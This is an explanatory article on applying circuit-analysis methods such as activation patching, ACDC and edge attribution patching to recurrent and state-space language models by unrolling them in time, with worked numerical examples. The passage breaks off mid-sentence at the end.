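# Circuit analysis of recurrent and state-space models by unrolling them in time

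## Recurrent models, state-space models and circuits

Circuit analysis explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the parts that produce it and the connections between them. Researchers built most of its tools for transformers, the architecture of most large language models. A recurrent network instead reads a sequence step by step, using the same weights (numbers fixed by training) at each step to update a state, the numbers it carries from one step to the next. To use the transformer tools on such a network, researchers unroll it by drawing one copy per step, which turns the loop into a graph without cycles. State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent models whose update is linear in the state, and they have brought recurrence back into large language models.

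Researchers studied the internals of recurrent networks long before transformers existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces this work back to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 plotted how a small network's state changed as it processed each word of a sentence. Other groups in the 1990s reduced recurrent networks to finite automata, simple machines that move between a few conditions by fixed rules. Around 2015, researchers found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Most of this work established what a state contains. Circuit analysis must also identify which parts of the network put the information there and which parts use it later. Barez and colleagues still list extending such methods beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

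### The recurrent update

The plain recurrent network has one equation:

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, a list of numbers representing a token (a word or piece of a word), and $h_t$ is the state after that step. $W$ and $U$ are weight matrices, and $f$ is a nonlinear function that squashes each number into a fixed range. The network can use information from earlier in the sequence only through $h_{t-1}$.

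Repeatedly multiplying by the same $W$ tends to make training signals vanish or explode. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) reduces this problem with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old content to keep and how much new content to add. The network computes them from the current input and the previous state.

State-space models take another way out. They come from control theory, as Danielle and Paulo explain in an introductory post on LessWrong, where engineers use them to describe systems that change continuously in time. Cut into discrete steps, the model becomes

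$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t + D x_t$$

The squashing function $f$ is gone. $A$ determines what happens to the old state, $B$ determines what the current token adds to it (the write), and $C$ takes information out of the state (the read). $D$ passes the current input directly to the output.

### Inside a Mamba layer

Mamba makes $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the current token and wraps the state update in several other operations. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a version with 370 million weights and 48 layers. Its layers communicate through a residual stream, which holds a vector of 1,024 numbers for each token. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back in. A layer applies the same sequence of operations at every token.

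1. Input projection. A matrix turns the token's 1,024 numbers into 2,048 channels. A second matrix produces another set of 2,048 numbers, which skips the next two operations and goes directly to the gate.
2. Short convolution. In each channel the layer takes a weighted sum of the values at the current token and the three tokens before it, then applies a nonlinear function. Danielle and Paulo illustrate the sliding sum with the weights −1, 2, 3 and the sequence 4, 5, 6, 7 and so on: the first output is −4 + 10 + 18 = 24, and the next is 28.
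3. State update. Each channel has its own small state of 16 numbers, which the layer updates by $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$ and reads as $C_t h_t$, plus the direct term $D x_t$. The $x_t$ in this equation is the output of the convolution.
4. Multiplicative gate. The layer multiplies each channel's output by a number computed from the set that skipped ahead, and can so turn a channel down to almost nothing.
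5. Output projection. A last matrix maps the 2,048 channels back to 1,024 numbers and adds them to the residual stream.

Most of the difficulty in later sections comes from the third operation. The layer computes a positive step size $\Delta_t$ for each channel from the current token. It sets $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ is a negative number fixed by training, so every entry of $A_t$ lies between 0 and 1. It also scales the write by $\Delta_t$, so the step size controls both forgetting and writing. For an entry with $A = -1$, a step size of 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old number and gives the new content a weight of 0.1, while a step size of 3 keeps about 5% and gives the new content a weight of 3.

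The state of one layer has 32,768 entries (2,048 channels of 16 numbers each). The update does not mix these entries, since $A_t$ multiplies each by its own factor. Once the inputs are fixed, all the factors are fixed too, so one can multiply out the recurrence to get the weight of each earlier token in a later output (the layer's "hidden attention").

In each layer, only the convolution and the state update move information between tokens, and the convolution reaches back only three tokens. Anyone tracing how a name at the start of a sentence affects a word at the end therefore has two operations to examine in each layer.

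### A matrix as state

Several newer recurrent layers keep a matrix as their state and treat it as a lookup table. In Gated DeltaNet, the most common of them in current open models, each token produces a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, both of them vectors. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, gives the update as

$$S_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

The last term writes a new entry to the state. The matrix $k_t v_t^\top$ stores the value $v_t$ under the key $k_t$, and a later token retrieves the value by multiplying the state with a query vector similar to the key. The gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks the whole state, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the new entry is written.

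The term in parentheses gives the "delta rule" its name. Suppose both gates are 1 and the key has length 1. Reading the new state with $k_t$ then returns exactly $v_t$, because the term in parentheses first removes whatever the old state held under that key. Without that term, the same read returns the sum of the old and new values. This simpler scheme is linear attention, which *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) derives as a special case of the general state-space update.

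RWKV-7 also keeps a matrix, but Young classes its write as rank 2, meaning it takes two key-value pairs to describe, while Gated DeltaNet's rank-1 write takes only one. Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, has a simpler rule that fades its state by a single number per step. These differences matter for tracing information. In Mamba, a later token can only shrink what an earlier token wrote, whereas in Gated DeltaNet it can also erase part of the earlier write, and which part depends on how much the two keys overlap. Gated DeltaNet's more complex rule seems to be worth it for performance, since models using it beat models with Mamba-2 on long-context reasoning when Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared layer types under identical conditions.

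### A fixed state against a growing cache

A transformer handles the past in another way. Its attention layers also compute keys, values and queries, but they keep every key and value in a cache. To produce an output at position $t$, the layer compares the current query with all the stored keys and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_j)}$$

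After 100,000 tokens, the key-value cache holds 100,000 pairs. A Gated DeltaNet unit in the small Qwen model that Young studied still holds one matrix of 16,384 numbers, the same size as after the first token. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the cache eidetic memory and the fixed-size matrix fading memory.

The cache makes circuit analysis easier. If token 900 uses information from token 5, the number $a_{900,5}$ measures that link, and a researcher can cut only that link. In a recurrent layer, the information from token 5 has gone through 895 more updates by token 900, and it shares the state with information from the tokens in between. If each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be mutually orthogonal, so in a long text some keys must overlap.

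Evidence suggests that in models with both recurrent and attention layers, the recurrent layers matter for long-range processing and can't be ignored. Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced the recurrent layers of such models with attention restricted to a window of recent tokens. The windowed versions did at least 5.5% worse, in relative terms, on long-context tests, even where the window took two to four times as much memory as the recurrent state, so the compressed state was evidently supplying something that a verbatim record of recent tokens could not.

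### Circuits and how researchers test them

Searching for a circuit requires a narrow task. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used indirect object identification, a standard test in the field. A typical prompt starts with "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office" and ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The correct next word is "Lucas", the only friend not yet mentioned in the second sentence.

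Circuit analysis also uses a computational graph. A node is a piece of computation whose output one can record and change, such as layer 39 at the last token of the prompt. An edge is a route by which the output of one node enters the input of another, such as from layer 15 to layer 39. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so it has an edge to every later layer. The 48 layers of this Mamba model therefore have 1,128 edges between them, before the edges are split by token. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for the behaviour, in this case the few layers and edges that carry "Lucas" from the first sentence to the end of the prompt.

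A language model gives each possible next token a score, called its logit. The logit difference, a measure of the model's success, is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. If the right answer, "Lucas", gets 14 and a wrong one, "Isaac", gets 11, the difference is 3.

Activation patching then tests which nodes affect the answer. The researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt, such as one where Lauren and *Lucas* give the necklace, so that the right answer becomes Isaac. She records an internal value from that run, substitutes it for the corresponding value in a run on the original prompt, and measures how much the logit difference changes. If patching layer 39 makes the model answer Isaac, then layer 39 carries information that the answer depends on. Edge patching applies the same test to a single connection between two layers. The researcher subtracts the earlier layer's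 contribution from the later layer's input and adds the contribution it made in the corrupted run. All other layers still receive the earlier layer's original contribution.

Resample ablation replaces a value with one from another prompt. Zero ablation is cruder and sets the value to zero, as if the layer had added nothing to the residual stream. Zeros can put the network in a state it never reaches in ordinary use, where it may fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Resampling avoids this problem but removes only what differs between the two prompts. Both necklace prompts call for a name, so a layer that only raises the scores of names in general would have about the same output in both. Zero ablation would reveal that layer's contribution, which resampling would miss.

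Raw logit differences vary from prompt to prompt, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso rescale them:

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{original}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A result of 1 means the patched model behaves as the unpatched model does on the original prompt, and 0 means it behaves as the unpatched model does on the corrupted one. If the original difference is 3, the corrupted difference is −1 and the patched difference is 1, the result is 0.5.

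The same scale measures faithfulness, which is how well a circuit alone reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. To measure it, researchers resample everything outside the circuit and leave the circuit intact. A score of 0.9 means the circuit preserves 90% of the gap between the two prompts. Researchers choose how high the score has to be. A faithful circuit may still be hard to understand because, as Ensign and Garriga-Alonso point out, automated circuit searches return a list of nodes and edges with no explanation of what each node does.

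### Hybrid models in 2026

Circuit analysis of recurrent models has become less of a niche interest in the past few years because many of the large open models are now hybrids, in which most of the layers that move information between tokens are recurrent and a minority use attention. Raschka's *hybrid attention* describes the pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which repeats three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer throughout the stack. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, uses a refinement called Kimi Delta Attention, which fades each feature channel of the state at its own rate. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* counts 69 such layers out of 93. On 30 November, the research institute Ai2 released a family of small hybrids for researchers. Its *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as a modern counterpart to Pythia, a much-studied model suite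 from 2023.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 45 (Gated DeltaNet) | 15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 24 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 (Mamba-2) | 6 |
| Olmicro, all five sizes | 80% (Gated DeltaNet) | 20% |

Qwen's developers are continuing with this approach. In August they published Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as a preview of the architecture planned for Qwen 4. It combines Gated DeltaNet with a sparse form of attention, according to PyTorchKR (2026) in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*. Qwen 4 followed in December, and merve and Yakefu (2026) introduced it on the 4th in *Welcome Qwen 4*.

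Developers replace attention layers with recurrent ones to reduce memory use and generate text faster. Chattopadhyay and colleagues converted half the attention layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which roughly halved its memory use and let it generate text up to 2.3 times as fast on long inputs. But an account of such a model that covers only the attention layers omits most of the places where one token can influence another. Resources for studying these models are starting to appear. TransformerLens, a software library for recording and editing what happens inside language models, now has an adapter for Qwen3.5, and Olmicro comes with 1,707 checkpoints saved during training.

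Recurrence can also run through a network's depth. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times to each token, which raises much the same problem for circuit analysis as repeating weights through time.

Circuit analysis of transformers implicitly relies on the fact that any path through the model's graph passes through a given layer only once, even though each layer is applied to every token. Each stage along the path has its own weights, so explaining what a node does in the circuit means explaining what those weights do there. In the unrolled graph of a recurrent network, a path from token 5 to token 900 goes through the same weights hundreds of times, each time with a different state. The unrolled graph has no cycles, so the tools used on transformers still run on it, but people may not be able to understand the circuits they return, because one set of weights serves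 every step and the state accumulates many things at once.

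## How a recurrent network is unrolled into a graph

A diagram of a recurrent network contains a loop because the state produced by each update is an input to the next. *Architectural Complexity Measures of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) gives a formal account of how to remove the loop. Each edge in the diagram is labelled with its time delay, and an edge with a delay of one step becomes a series of edges, each running from one time step to the next. This produces an endless repeating graph, which has no cycles because no edge runs backwards in time. Circuit analysis works on a finite stretch of this graph.

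1. Fix the input length. A prompt of 20 tokens needs 20 steps.
2. Copy the network once per step. Every copy has the same weights, and copy $t$ receives token $t$.
3. Draw the state edges. The state that leaves copy $t-1$ enters copy $t$, and the first copy receives a starting state, usually all zeros. In a model with several recurrent layers, each layer has its own chain of state edges.
4. Choose what counts as a node. It could be a layer's whole state at one step, a single number (neuron) in that state, one token's write, or the output of a layer at one token.

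The first three steps require almost no judgement. For any input of the chosen length, the unrolled graph computes exactly the same function as the looped network, because it performs the same operations in the same order. It cannot process longer inputs, since a 21st token would need another copy and new edges.

The fourth step is up to the analyst. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), what nodes and edges stand for depends on the architecture and on the level of detail the user wants. Even after choosing the nodes, the analyst can draw the edges in different ways. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) points out that many researchers draw an edge from each layer to every later one, although the program that runs the model only adds each layer's output to a running total. Similarly, when the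 state is linear, the analyst can draw the influence of token 1 on token 3 as a path through the state at token 2, or multiply out the recurrence and draw a direct edge.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the choice of node as a hypothesis in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. For instance, if one entry of the state seems to hold a piece of information, the researcher should check whether the other entries hold it too.

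### A three-step example

Take a network whose state is a single number:

$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_3$$

It starts from zero and receives the inputs 4, 2 and 1. The states are then

- $h_1 = 4$
- $h_2 = 0.5 \times 4 + 2 = 4$
- $h_3 = 0.5 \times 4 + 1 = 3$

so the output is 6. To see where the 6 comes from, follow each input forward. The 4 passes through two state links, which halve it twice, and the output doubles what remains: $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 2$. The second input passes through one link and contributes $2 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 2$. The last contributes $1 \times 2 = 2$. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) sorts the influences in a trained recurrent network in the same way, by the number of steps an input has to stay in the state before it reaches the output.

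Now cut the state links, which here means setting what they carry to zero.

| Links cut | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Step 1 to step 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Step 2 to step 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 2 | 4 |

The two separate drops add up to 6, but cutting both links together produces a drop of only 4. The link into step 3 carries all the information the network retains from earlier inputs, including what is left of the first. Once that link is cut, also cutting the earlier one has no further effect.

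The later state edge also scores twice as high as the earlier one, although both perform the same operation with the same weight. Its score is higher only because it carries contributions from more inputs. In a 100-step network where every input contributes equally to the output, cutting the last state edge would change the output 99 times as much as cutting the first. A high score on a late state edge is therefore weak evidence that the network does anything special at that step.

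### Replacing a state, a write or a weight

Activation patching in a recurrent network can replace the whole state at a step or only what that step writes to the state. Suppose the corrupted inputs are 0, 6 and 1, which give the states 0, 6 and 4 and an output of 8. Patching the whole state at step 2 replaces the original 4 with the corrupted 6, and the output rises from 6 to 8. Patching only the write at step 2 replaces the input 2 with 6 but keeps the memory of the first input, so the output rises from 6 to 10. Patching only the write at step 1 lowers the output from 6 to 4. The state patch combines this rise of 4 and fall of 2, so neither effect can be determined from its net rise of 2 alone.

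Patching a layer's state replaces everything the layer has stored there. In a language model, the other layers keep their own states, and in Mamba the short convolution also carries information from the last few tokens without going through the state. If patching one layer's state has no effect, that doesn't show that the model forgot the information, because the information may have taken another route.

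Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, swapped the whole model's recurrent state in two small hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. They prepared two contexts, each with a different small dictionary and an instruction to answer in a different language, then combined the attention cache from context A with the recurrent state from context B and asked a question. In at least 99% of cases, the models answered with the dictionary value from A in the language requested in B. This is strong evidence that the recurrent state controlled the language of the answer, but because the swap replaced the entire state, it can't show which part was responsible.

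Afendulev and colleagues also ran tests in which they kept one kind of memory and reset the other, but they warn that this creates combinations that never occur in ordinary use. Some of the resulting failures may come from the mismatch itself. The swap creates a milder mismatch because both memories come from real text, although no single text would have produced them together.

Because all the copies use the same state format, a researcher can take the replacement state from another step of the same run as well as from another prompt. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of looped transformers, distinguishes these "temporal" swaps from swaps between examples and from transplants to another token position. Temporal swaps test whether two steps can use each other's states, while swaps between examples test what the content of a state does.

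Replacing a single write is a much narrower change. In Gated DeltaNet, Young subtracts a token's own write from the state, adds a different one and lets the model run on. The original and patched runs add the same new writes at every later step, so these cancel in the difference between the two runs, $\delta S$:

$$\delta S_{t+1} = \alpha_{t+1}\,(I - \beta_{t+1} k_{t+1} k_{t+1}^\top)\,\delta S_t$$

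Later steps only shrink the change or erase part of it. They apply the same factors in both runs because this layer's gates and keys depend on the layers below it, which the patch doesn't change. An LSTM computes its gates from the previous state, so a changed write can also alter what the network later keeps and adds.

Mamba computes the write, the step size and the read from the same vector, the input to the state update. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso intervened on this vector, among other places. Patching it changes what the token adds to the state, how much of the old state survives and what the layer reads out at that token. To isolate the write, one has to patch only the product $B_t x_t$.

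The effect also depends on what replaces the old write. In one layer of a small Qwen model, Young found that replacing the write with a random one disturbed the output about twice as much as deleting it. A large effect from a random replacement may therefore come mostly from the noise it adds, and only partly from the information it removes.

Changing a weight differs from both kinds of patch because it affects every step at once. Lowering the 0.5 in the example to 0.4 gives an output of 4.88. Lowering it only on the link into step 2 gives 5.6, and only on the link into step 3 gives 5.2. The unrolled graph allows these single-step changes, but a looped diagram with a single weight can't represent the resulting network, because the weight now differs between steps. Such a diagram also can't represent a circuit that keeps a state link at one step and drops it at the next, which raises the question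 of whether one account can cover all steps.

### How the graph grows

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso drew a fairly coarse graph of their 48-layer Mamba. Its 50 nodes are the token embedding (the vector that represents a token when it enters the model), the 48 layers and the output. The graph has 1,225 edges: 48 from the embedding to the layers, 1,128 between layers, 48 from the layers to the output, and one from the embedding straight to the output.

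Treating each token position separately multiplies the 1,225 edges by the number of tokens in the prompt. One of their prompts has 20 tokens, so its graph has 24,500 edges. The graph for a 1,000-token text would have 1,225,000 edges.

These edges connect layers at the same token, and all movement along the sequence happens inside the layer nodes. To show that movement, a researcher has to add state edges from each token to the next. Treating each layer's state as one node adds 48 × 19 = 912 edges for the 20-token prompt, which is few enough to search, but each edge carries the layer's entire state. Treating each of the state's 32,768 entries as its own node separates them but adds almost 30 million edges, too many for anyone to read, and a single entry may not mean anything.

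A common shortcut is to add up each edge's scores over all tokens. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, found that this loses important edges in GPT-2 small, a transformer. If an edge helps the answer at one token and hurts it at another, its scores cancel. When they ranked the edges with and without this cancellation, 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed between the two rankings. Rankings made by a single method on different data samples differed by only 3.9%. Adding up scores can also push an edge with many small effects above one with a single large effect.

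Keeping tokens apart makes it hard to combine scores across prompts, which vary in length and wording. Token 7 may be a name in one prompt and a verb in the next, so averaging its scores makes no sense. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched individual tokens, they avoided this problem by using only templates with the names in the same positions. Haklay and colleagues instead labeled stretches of text by their role, such as "subject", and combined scores by label. On a task about comparing years, their position-aware circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

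### Testing each edge with ACDC

Graphs of this size have to be searched automatically. The best-known method is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced for transformers. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC's way of drawing the graph, with edges between all layers through the residual stream, has since become standard.

ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it patches the incoming edges one at a time and measures how far the output has moved from the full model's output. If removing the edge increases this distance by less than a threshold $\tau$, the edge stays out for good:

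$$D(\text{model}, \text{circuit without edge}) - D(\text{model}, \text{circuit}) < \tau$$

$D$ is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Every test needs another run of the model.

On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 small has to continue with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. It was less reliable on other tasks. Conmy and colleagues report that the results depend heavily on the measure of success and the kind of corruption, and in one case on the order in which ACDC tested the edges. ACDC also tends to miss parts of the model that make the right answer less likely.

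The threshold creates a further risk in recurrent networks, as the three-step example shows. Let $D$ be the distance from the original output of 6, set $\tau$ to 3 and use zeros as the corrupted values. ACDC keeps the state link into step 3, because cutting it would lower the output by 4. It then removes the last input, which lowers the output by only 2. Removing the link from step 1 to step 2 lowers it by another 2, and so does removing the second input. Each drop is below the threshold, but together they reduce the output to 0, and the state link that ACDC kept now carries only zero.

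A lower threshold would solve the problem here, but a state that sums a hundred small writes may need a threshold so low that the "circuit" contains nearly every token. Measuring faithfulness afterwards shows when a circuit is empty, but it doesn't produce one small enough to read.

### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the separate tests with one calculation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, run the model once on the original prompt and once on the corrupted prompt, then compute gradients backwards through the original run. A gradient says how fast the output changes as one internal value changes slightly. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the score is

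$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u^{\text{corrupted}} - z_u^{\text{original}})^\top\, \nabla_v M$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of node $u$, $M$ is the measure of success (such as the logit difference), and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to the input of $v$. The score is the size of the change multiplied by how sensitive $M$ is to it. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest scores.

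In the three-step example, each state link carries a value of 2. The output changes by 2 for each unit that enters step 3 and by 1 for each unit that enters step 2. EAP therefore predicts that the output will drop by 4 if the link into step 3 is cut and by 2 if the link into step 2 is cut. Both predictions are exact because the network is linear, but they can't be added together because the earlier link affects the output through the later one.

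Real models are nonlinear, so EAP's estimates are inexact. Syed and colleagues found that on a task about completing Python documentation, EAP scores only weakly matched the effects of actual patches, with an $R^2$ of 0.27 (1 would be perfect). EAP also estimated effects at roughly twice their true size. It still recovered known circuits better than ACDC overall, with a small fraction of the computation. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did this on Mamba.

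EAP can go wrong when the gradient is near zero at the original run's values. Suppose an internal value is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the network passes it through tanh, a squashing function with outputs between −1 and 1. The output actually changes from 0.995 to 0, but EAP predicts a change of only 0.03 because tanh is nearly flat at 3.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduce this error with integrated gradients. They blend the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, compute the gradient for each blend and use the average:

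$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u^{\text{corrupted}} - z_u^{\text{original}})^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(\text{corrupted} + \tfrac{k}{m}(\text{original} - \text{corrupted})\right)$$

They use $m = 5$ blends. For the tanh example, this gives an estimate of 0.70, which is still too low but large enough to reveal the edge. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits were at least as faithful as those from plain EAP, although circuits based on actual patches were sometimes more faithful than either.

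Faithful circuits can still vary with the settings of the search. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) compared 330 circuits that automatic searches produced in GPT-2 small under different settings. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the circuits all fell within the same small part of the graph, but just 7 edges appeared in more than 80% of them. Searching an unrolled graph involves choosing time steps as well as components, so a researcher should repeat the search before relying heavily on any one state edge.

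### Why gradients through many steps can mislead

To score an early state edge, EAP needs the gradient of the output with respect to an early state. The chain rule gives this as a product with one factor for every step in between:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_1} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_T}\,\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1}$$

If every factor between successive states is 0.5, their product over twenty steps is about one millionth. In a linear network, this number is accurate because the input has almost no remaining effect on the state. When the state is a list of numbers, each factor is a matrix called a Jacobian.

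EAP's gradient-based estimate may be badly wrong in a nonlinear network. For example, a one-number memory with the update $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1})$ works like a switch. It settles near +0.995 or −0.995 and stays there, so it can store a yes or a no indefinitely. At either resting point, each step multiplies small changes by about 0.03, so after ten steps the gradient is below one part in a trillion. EAP therefore estimates that the early state has essentially no effect, but patching that state from +0.995 to −0.995 also flips the final state, a change of almost 2.

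Integrated gradients are also unreliable here. If we interpolate the early state itself using five points, all five miss the narrow region around zero where the switch flips, and the estimated effect stays near zero. With two points, one lands exactly on zero, where each step triples a small change. Over ten steps the gradient grows to 59,049, so the estimated effect is about 59,000. Only running the actual patch gives the correct effect of 2.

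Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found a similar failure in trained LSTMs. They generated noisy sequences of 100 steps and hid a signal in some of the features between steps 30 and 70. The LSTM classified 98.6% of the sequences correctly, so it must have used the signal, but a map of the gradients with respect to the inputs had an overlap of 0.000 with the signal's location. The overlap measure is strict, since even the best of their alternatives scored only 0.124. The LSTM's score rose to 0.019 when the signal was in the last 30 steps, which fits a bias towards recent inputs.

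Gradients are more reliable in Mamba and Gated DeltaNet. As long as the layers below stay the same, a recurrent layer's readout is linear in that layer's earlier state, so the gradient gives the exact effect of a state change on the readout across any number of time steps. Errors arise after the readout, from Gated DeltaNet's normalization of it and from the nonlinear layers above. They also arise from the gates when a patch changes a lower layer.

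Gates can make gradient-based predictions inaccurate because they multiply the state. Suppose a corrupted prompt raises the fraction of the state that a layer keeps from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers the incoming state from 4 to 2. The amount carried forward falls from 2 to 1.6, but gradients from the original run predict a rise of $0.5 \times (-2) + 4 \times 0.3 = 0.2$.

In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace such gradients with slopes they calculate from both runs. For a single value, this is the slope of the straight line between its two observed points, rather than the slope of the curve at one of them. For a product, they multiply each change by the average of the other quantity. In the example this gives $0.65 \times (-2) + 3 \times 0.3 = -0.4$, exactly the observed change. They carry the slopes backwards through attention and Gated DeltaNet's memory updates, and the final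 scores of the input tokens add up to the measured difference between the runs.

On Qwen3.5-9B, Liang and colleagues tested whether deleting the tokens their method ranked highest affected the model's response as predicted. Their method outperformed FlashTrace, an earlier method, on 9 of 13 tasks by one measure and on 12 by another. Because the scores are for tokens, they show which words mattered but not which state edges carried those words' effects.

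The usual advice is to shortlist edges with gradients and confirm them with patches. For state edges, this can miss an edge like the one in the switch, because an edge left off the shortlist is never patched. Patching a few whole states at widely spaced steps helps catch such omissions, and it takes only one run per state and doesn't depend on gradients.

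## The same weights at every step: one explanation or many

A search of the unrolled graph returns a step-specific circuit, whose nodes and edges are tied to particular time steps, such as an edge from neuron 4 at step 7 to neuron 2 at step 8. A step-shared circuit describes the mechanism once, in terms of the weights, and is meant to hold at every step. For example, it might say that neuron 4 always feeds neuron 2 one step later, with a weight of 1. Both may describe the same computation, but they differ in length and in what would prove them wrong. If the prompt has 20 tokens, only the step-shared circuit predicts how the model would process a 21st, and a single step at which the mechanism works differently is a counterexample to it.

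Some recurrent networks have a readable description that applies at every step. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues turned trained recurrent networks into Python code. Their method, MIPS, maps the network's state onto whole numbers, which makes the network a finite state machine, and then searches for a formula that reproduces the machine's transitions. It solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. The loop body in such a program describes every step, since the computer repeats the same instructions for each input. The networks for the other 30 tasks may still use simple algorithms, because MIPS can only find algorithms whose state fits whole numbers.

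### From shared weights to a shared explanation

The hope that other recurrent networks also have a short step-shared account rests on an argument of four lines:

1. The unrolled graph computes the same function as the recurrent network.
2. It contains a small circuit that faithfully reproduces the behaviour, and a search can find it.
3. Every copy of the network in the graph has the same weights.
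4. Therefore one short account of those weights explains the circuit at every step.

The unrolled graph matches the network only at the input length the researcher chose, so a circuit found in a ten-step graph is evidence about only those ten steps. To show that the circuit also works at an eleventh step, the researcher has to test longer inputs or prove that the mechanism carries over.

Whether a small faithful circuit exists depends on the network. GPT-2 small can compare years with a few dozen of its roughly 32,000 edges, but a recurrent network may well need a larger share of its edges, because a transformer can use a different layer for each stage of a computation, while a recurrent layer has to fit all the stages into one set of neurons. Faithfulness is usually an average over prompts, so a circuit can score well and still be wrong about the steps that matter in an unusual prompt.

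The weights are identical at every step by construction, but one explanation may not fit every step, because what a neuron does depends on the state as well as the weights. Take a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - s)$, where $s$ is a number stored in the state and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When $s$ is 0, the neuron copies every positive input, but when $s$ is 5, it outputs 0 for every input below 5.

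In a network made entirely of such neurons, this dependence has an exact form:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + u x_t) = D_t\,(W h_{t-1} + u x_t)$$

Here $u$ contains the input weights, and $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron whose sum is positive and a 0 for each neuron that ReLU switches off. If a small change in the state doesn't alter these on-off patterns, it affects the state three steps later through the product $D_{t+3} W D_{t+2} W D_{t+1} W$. The matrix $W$ is the same each time, but $D$ can change at every step, and with 16 neurons there are 65,536 possible patterns. One explanation can cover every step if only a few of these patterns occur, or if a simple rule determines when each one occurs. A linear recurrence with fixed coefficients has no $D_t$, so its weights have the same effect at every step.

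Adding up each edge's scores over all steps can hide such changes of role, because opposite effects cancel. Even without cancellation, the sum favours edges that have small effects at many positions. When Haklay and colleagues ranked edges in GPT-2 small by their total score, ignoring signs, the top 1% differed by 17.5% from a ranking by each edge's largest single score. Rankings produced by one method on different data samples differed by only 3.6%. State edges are probably especially prone to this problem, since the same edge recurs at every step and each recurrence can add a small score to its total.

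Position-aware circuit discovery is a compromise between one explanation for all steps and a separate explanation for each. It groups tokens into labelled stretches of text and builds a graph with one position per label. An edge's score is the sum of the scores of all the token-level edges between its two stretches, averaged over prompts. To test the finished circuit, the researcher expands each edge back into the token-level edges it stands for.

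A language model can write the labels, but it did better when Haklay and colleagues also specified which tokens most influenced the model under study. For prompts about years, it then split the starting year into its first two and last two digits, as human experts had done. Without this information, it kept all four digits together. Good labels evidently depend on how the network computes as well as what the text means.

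In a recurrent network, such labels could group the steps at which the weights play the same role. But scores can still cancel within a label, and the labels must come in the same order in every example. The fixed order is awkward for a task such as finding the second-largest number in a list, where the natural labels are "largest" and "second-largest" and either number may come first.

Even an account that is nearly right about a single step can fail over many steps, because the network feeds each state into the next update. Suppose the account is off by $\varepsilon$ at each step and the update multiplies any existing error by $a$. After $T$ steps the error is

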